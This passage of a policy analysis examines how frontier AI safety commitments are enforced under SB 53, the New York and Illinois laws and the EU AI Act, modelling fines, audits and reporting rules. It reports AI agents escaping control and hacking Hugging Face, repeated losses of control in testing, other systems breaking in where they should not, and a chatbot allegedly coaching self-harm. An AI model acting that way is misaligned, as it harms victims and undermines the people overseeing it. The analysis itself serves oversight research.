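| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The same | The same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| **Who looks for shortfalls** | No assigned assessor; the attorney general can investigate | An auditor hired by the developer every year | No assigned assessor; a state office receives reports | The European Commission |
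| **Who penalises** | A court, if the attorney general sues | The same | The same | The Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as Illinois | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Proof** | Presumably the usual civil standard, more likely than not | The same | The same | The Commission must find intent or negligence |
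| **Reply and appeal** | Defence in court, then appeal | The same | The same | Reply to preliminary findings, then review by the EU's Court of Justice |

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but it does not require anybody to check whether the developer follows the framework. The attorney general has to rely on published documents, tips from employees and the public, and his own investigations.

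The law also sets no standard of proof for penalties, although it does set one for employees who sue over retaliation. An employee only has to show that reporting a danger more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Legislators could treat broken commitments similarly. If the attorney general had plausible evidence that a developer skipped a test, the developer would have to prove that it ran the test. That would catch more violators, but it would also penalise compliant developers that kept poor records.

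SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework itself, so a developer that sincerely misread its framework might escape a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for not complying.

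New York's penalties also cover a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under these laws. California lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties but does not expressly bar private lawsuits.

### The Illinois audits

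Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside compliance review. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the requirement the first of its kind. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

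The auditor has to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". A developer that ran 38 of 40 promised tests might well have substantially complied. This wording makes auditors less likely to report trivial shortfalls, but it also allows them to overlook the two missing tests, even if one of them was important.

The developer must send the attorney general the report within 30 days, but may first remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The enforcer could therefore learn of fewer shortfalls than the auditor finds, as with the redacted reports of embedded assessors. The law exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected the state to obtain the full version sometimes.

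### The European Commission as assessor and enforcer

Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A Code of Practice published in 2025 turns these duties into more specific commitments, including a safety framework and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate it another way, as Meta must after declining to sign in 2025.

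Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches these duties. The fine is for breaking the Act rather than the code, but the Commission must take commitments the provider made under the code into account when setting the amount. A company therefore cannot escape its duties under the Act by rewriting its own framework.

The Commission can also fine providers for withholding documents it requests, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. Without these fines, a developer with something to hide would do best by refusing to cooperate, which would lower the catch rate. But the maximum fine is the same as for the underlying breach, so a developer that expects the evidence to prove a breach may still prefer to withhold it.

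Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of a larger fine gives a provider that did break the rules some reason not to appeal.

### Incidents that the authorities need not hear about

An enforcer without an assessor depends heavily on what developers report. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most categories in the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

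Incidents without casualties are often the best warning that a developer's safeguards are failing. If only one in twenty serious monitoring failures led to a reportable incident, an enforcer that relied on these reports would miss the rest, even if every developer reported honestly.

The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. According to California Attorney General Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. Illinois's 72-hour deadline similarly starts when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

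### Fines compared with a gain of $500 million

Suppose a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue could gain $500 million by skipping promised tests and releasing a model early. This illustrative gain is less than three days' revenue, so the true gain could be much larger if an early release won lasting customers.

The highest European fine for this company would be 3% of $65 billion, or $1.95 billion. It would deter the shortfall if falling short raised the company's risk of being penalised by more than 500/1,950, or about 0.26. An assessor that caught half of all shortfalls and an enforcer that penalised 52% of the correct reports would barely meet this threshold, if they never penalised a compliant developer.

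A $1 million fine cannot deter the shortfall at any level of accuracy. Even if violators always paid it and compliant developers never did, the company would still be $499 million better off by falling short. The table shows how this changes if a court counts many violations. The last column uses the 0.69 difference from the earlier example of a good assessor and a careful enforcer.

| Penalty | Amount | Difference in penalty risk needed to deter a gain of $500 million | Largest gain deterred if the difference is 0.69 |
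|---|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $1.95 billion | 0.26 | $1.35 billion |
| EU fine of 1% of turnover | $650 million | 0.77 | $449 million |
| California, one violation | $1 million | Impossible | $690,000 |
| California, 200 violations | $200 million | Impossible | $138 million |
| New York or Illinois, 200 violations | $598 million | 0.84 | $413 million |

SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a developer skipped 40 promised tests on each of five models, a court might find 200 violations, five, or one. At the maximum fine and a difference of 0.69, California would have to penalize about 725 violations to deter a developer from seeking the assumed gain. New York would have to penalize about 243, if every violation after the first counts as a subsequent violation.

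According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) contains an earlier New York text that also allowed fines of up to $10 million. A single $10 million fine would still be far too small to deter a company from breaking a promise for the assumed gain. But at a difference of 0.69, it would deter a company that stood to gain up to $6.9 million, compared with $690,000 for a $1 million fine.

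The low maximum penalty can still deter developers from failing to publish required documents. Writing a safety report probably costs a large developer much less than $1 million once it has done the tests, and a missing report is easy to spot. But the same maximum applies to skipping the tests, which can save far more.

The European maximum fine is a weaker deterrent when companies grow quickly, because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year, while the gain from an early release depends on the current market. If the company's revenue had been $20 billion in the previous year, the maximum fine would be $600 million, and the difference in penalty risk would have to exceed 0.83 for the fine to deter the company. The Commission may also choose a fine well below the maximum, and the experiments described earlier suggest that people are less willing to impose large fines when they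 are unsure of guilt.

### Taking back the profit

California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's general unfair-competition law, which has long capped civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. This cap is lower than SB 53's, but California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each customer a company misled. At a difference of 0.69, the maximum penalties for about 290,000 violations would deter a gain of $500 million, and a misleading statement about a popular product could easily reach that many people.

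The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Like a duty to correct a violation, surrendering profits rarely deters on its own but makes a fine more effective. With a 72% risk of penalty for violators and 3% for compliant developers, a violator would keep the $500 million gain only 28% of the time, so the fine needed to deter it would fall from about $725 million to about $203 million.

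This assumes a court can work out what the developer gained. The court could calculate the sales from an early release but would struggle to put a value on lessons from a risky experiment that improved the company's later models.

### Who may audit in California, and what an audit is worth in court

In September 2026, California passed two laws about auditors. Mondaq explains that neither obliges an AI company to have an audit.

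Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 requires registration for anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and keep each report for ten years. The state can remove auditors that break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

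SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they can assess AI risks. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the preparations forward. The state must publish the criteria for this tier by May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

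Under SB 813, if somebody sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit of the company is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If they do, an audit that misses a violation could help the company in court when someone else discovers it.

Suppose that, without an audit, a court would find against 60% of developers that broke their promises and 10% of those that kept them. The table shows four ways an audit might change these rates. In all four, the auditor wrongly fails 10% of compliant developers.

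| Effect of the audit in court | Violator loses the case | Compliant developer loses the case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| A pass halves the risk; the auditor catches 80% of violators | 54% | 5.5% | 48.5 points |
| A pass halves the risk; the auditor catches 40% | 42% | 5.5% | 36.5 points |
| Any audit halves the risk, whatever its result | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
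| A pass halves the risk and a failure raises it, to 80% for violators and 20% for compliant developers; the auditor catches 80% | 70% | 6.5% | 63.5 points |

The protection hardly weakens deterrence and nearly halves the risk to compliant developers if the auditor is good, but it mainly helps violators if the auditor is poor. The fourth case is the most worrying because the law, as Mondaq describes it, refers to the company having had an audit, not having passed one. If courts gave credit for the audit alone, a company could benefit from an audit it failed.

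The last case works best, but the person suing has to learn that the company failed. Courts could help by giving credit only to companies that disclose the whole report. They could also give less credit for a brief audit of documents than for one that tested the systems involved in the harm.

### What California's experts recommended

In his order, Newsom also asked four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, how to strengthen the state's laws. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the questions, which included whether to place auditors inside AI companies and whether to make incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable.

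Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also limit the use of AI to build more advanced AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes several proposals that bear directly on errors:

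- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise.
- It would consider assigning auditors to companies itself, instead of letting companies hire them.
- Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state would hear about more kinds of incident.
- Legal protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

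All four would probably raise the catch rate, and having the state assign auditors would remove their fear of losing clients. The experts also suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing cluster. The surcharge could discourage audits while they are voluntary, but should do little harm once they are compulsory.

The strongest proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. CalMatters says the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company with $65 billion in revenue would lose about $178 million in revenue for each day without sales, so an order that stopped all its services for eleven days would cost it about as much as the highest European fine. An official might have to give the order before anyone could hear the company's side. Compliant developers could avoid the order by containing the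 system themselves, but that doesn't help a company whose system officials have wrongly judged dangerous.

These are recommendations, and the legislature was not due to return until 7 December. Until it passes new laws, SB 53's fines and reporting rules remain as they are.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. As National Law Review describes it, each company promises four layers of control:

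1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. No federal agency supervises compliance, and companies may choose their own auditors and keep the reports private. In the deterrence condition, the official penalty *F* is zero, so even accurate audits give companies no official reason to comply. They could still help a well-meaning board discover that its managers have not followed its instructions.

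Consumer law may still penalize a company for breaking a voluntary promise. In its suit, California claims that OpenAI misled the public with untrue assurances about its safeguards and monitoring. This suggests that a company could face a similar claim if it advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. Such a claim would be hard to prove, because the accord asks for "robust" controls without defining the term.

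### Losses that need no verdict

Customers, investors and business partners can act on an accusation at once, without a hearing or a standard of proof.

Suppose a public accusation costs the company *R* in lost profits, and the assessor publicly accuses 80% of violators and 10% of compliant developers. Violating then raises the company's expected loss by 0.7 × *R*. This deters a violation that would gain the company $500 million if *R* is above about $714 million, or about 1.1% of its yearly revenue. If half of each lost dollar of sales would have been profit, customers would have to withdraw 2.2% of their spending to cause that loss. This is much more plausible than 725 separate fines under SB 53.

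The result depends on how well accusations separate violators from compliant developers. If outsiders see so little that they accuse 60% of violators and 40% of compliant developers, *R* has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter violations. Compliant developers would then lose $1 billion each on average, twice what they could have gained by breaking the promise, so they would have a strong reason to stop making such promises.

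No study appears to have measured how much business a frontier developer loses after such an accusation. Customers may not leave if the danger is mainly to other people or if the alternatives have had similar incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have been. Investors may be more attentive, since unresolved problems can lead to lawsuits. Mondaq advises them to ask whether a company has been audited, what the audit found and how the company responded.

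Lawsuits are more reliable than newspaper stories, but less reliable than official fines, at punishing only companies that are at fault. A court eventually hears both sides, but the company pays for its defence from the start and may not recover the money even if it wins. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a single mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. Suits like these concern harm to particular people, so they put little pressure on a developer that skips tests but harms no one.

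Losing access to a market could be the most expensive sanction. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the example company's revenue, a complete halt there would cost it $250 million a week in sales. With a difference in risk of 0.5, the halt would have to last at least four weeks to deter a shortfall that brings the assumed gain, and longer if one counts only lost profits.

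New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a required share (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Illinois has a similar rule. But these statements mainly identify the company and its owners, so a developer that broke its safety promises could still file one truthfully.

### The enforcement record

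By December 2026, apparently no authority had penalised a frontier developer for breaking a safety commitment. Private organisations had made detailed allegations under SB 53, but no penalty or court ruling under that law had become public. The main formal actions during the year were these:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Sexual images made without consent using xAI's Grok | No penalty announced |
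| September | California's attorney general announces a formal investigation of OpenAI, followed by a subpoena | The Hugging Face attack and other security incidents | Lawsuit in November |
| October | Eight states sue OpenAI | Claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Undecided |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Loss of control over AI agents and misleading claims about safety | Undecided |

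The first two rows come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Reuters reports that the November suit is the first by any state over the cyberattacks and that several attorneys general are investigating breaches linked to OpenAI's models.

The Californian suit comes closest to enforcing a safety commitment, because it claims that OpenAI broke its own policies, but its title page does not cite SB 53. One likely reason is that the unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws offer more remedies, including court orders to change how the company tests its models. These laws also apply to promises that a company made outside its published framework.

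The case shows that an enforcer can learn things outsiders cannot. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But this is not a count of shortfalls, because a company can lose control of an agent without breaking any of its promises.

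California's lawsuit against OpenAI also shows how difficult it can be to get evidence. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI maintains that it has cooperated constructively. If the state is right, a developer can make a penalty less likely even after an assessor or a victim has exposed the problem, which lowers *c* without affecting the assessor's catch rate.

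This record is far too limited to estimate *c* or *d*. That would require a set of reports the enforcer had finished ruling on and reliable knowledge of which reports were correct, and neither exists. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's later models and Google's Deep Think have not led to a public penalty, but nobody with authority has determined whether they involved real shortfalls.

Even if all three had been real and the enforcer had closed every case without a penalty, that would be only weak evidence that *c* was low. An enforcer that penalised 63% of correct reports would still have a 5% chance of penalising none of three. After 30 correct reports without a penalty, one could be fairly confident that *c* was below about 10%, but frontier developers may not produce that many clear cases for years.

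*d* is even harder to estimate, because doing so requires reports that somebody has shown to be mistaken. An attorney general who drops a weak case rarely explains why, and a company that settles may do so to avoid the expense of a trial. The absence of wrongful penalties so far is also uninformative, because there have been no penalties of any kind for broken safety commitments.

California's official statistics will help only a little. From January 2027, the state must publish yearly reports on critical incidents and employees' disclosures, but these will contain only anonymous, combined figures. A public record of each completed case, showing what the assessor reported, what the enforcer decided and why, would be more useful. Researchers could then compare those decisions with evidence that emerged later and start to estimate both rates.
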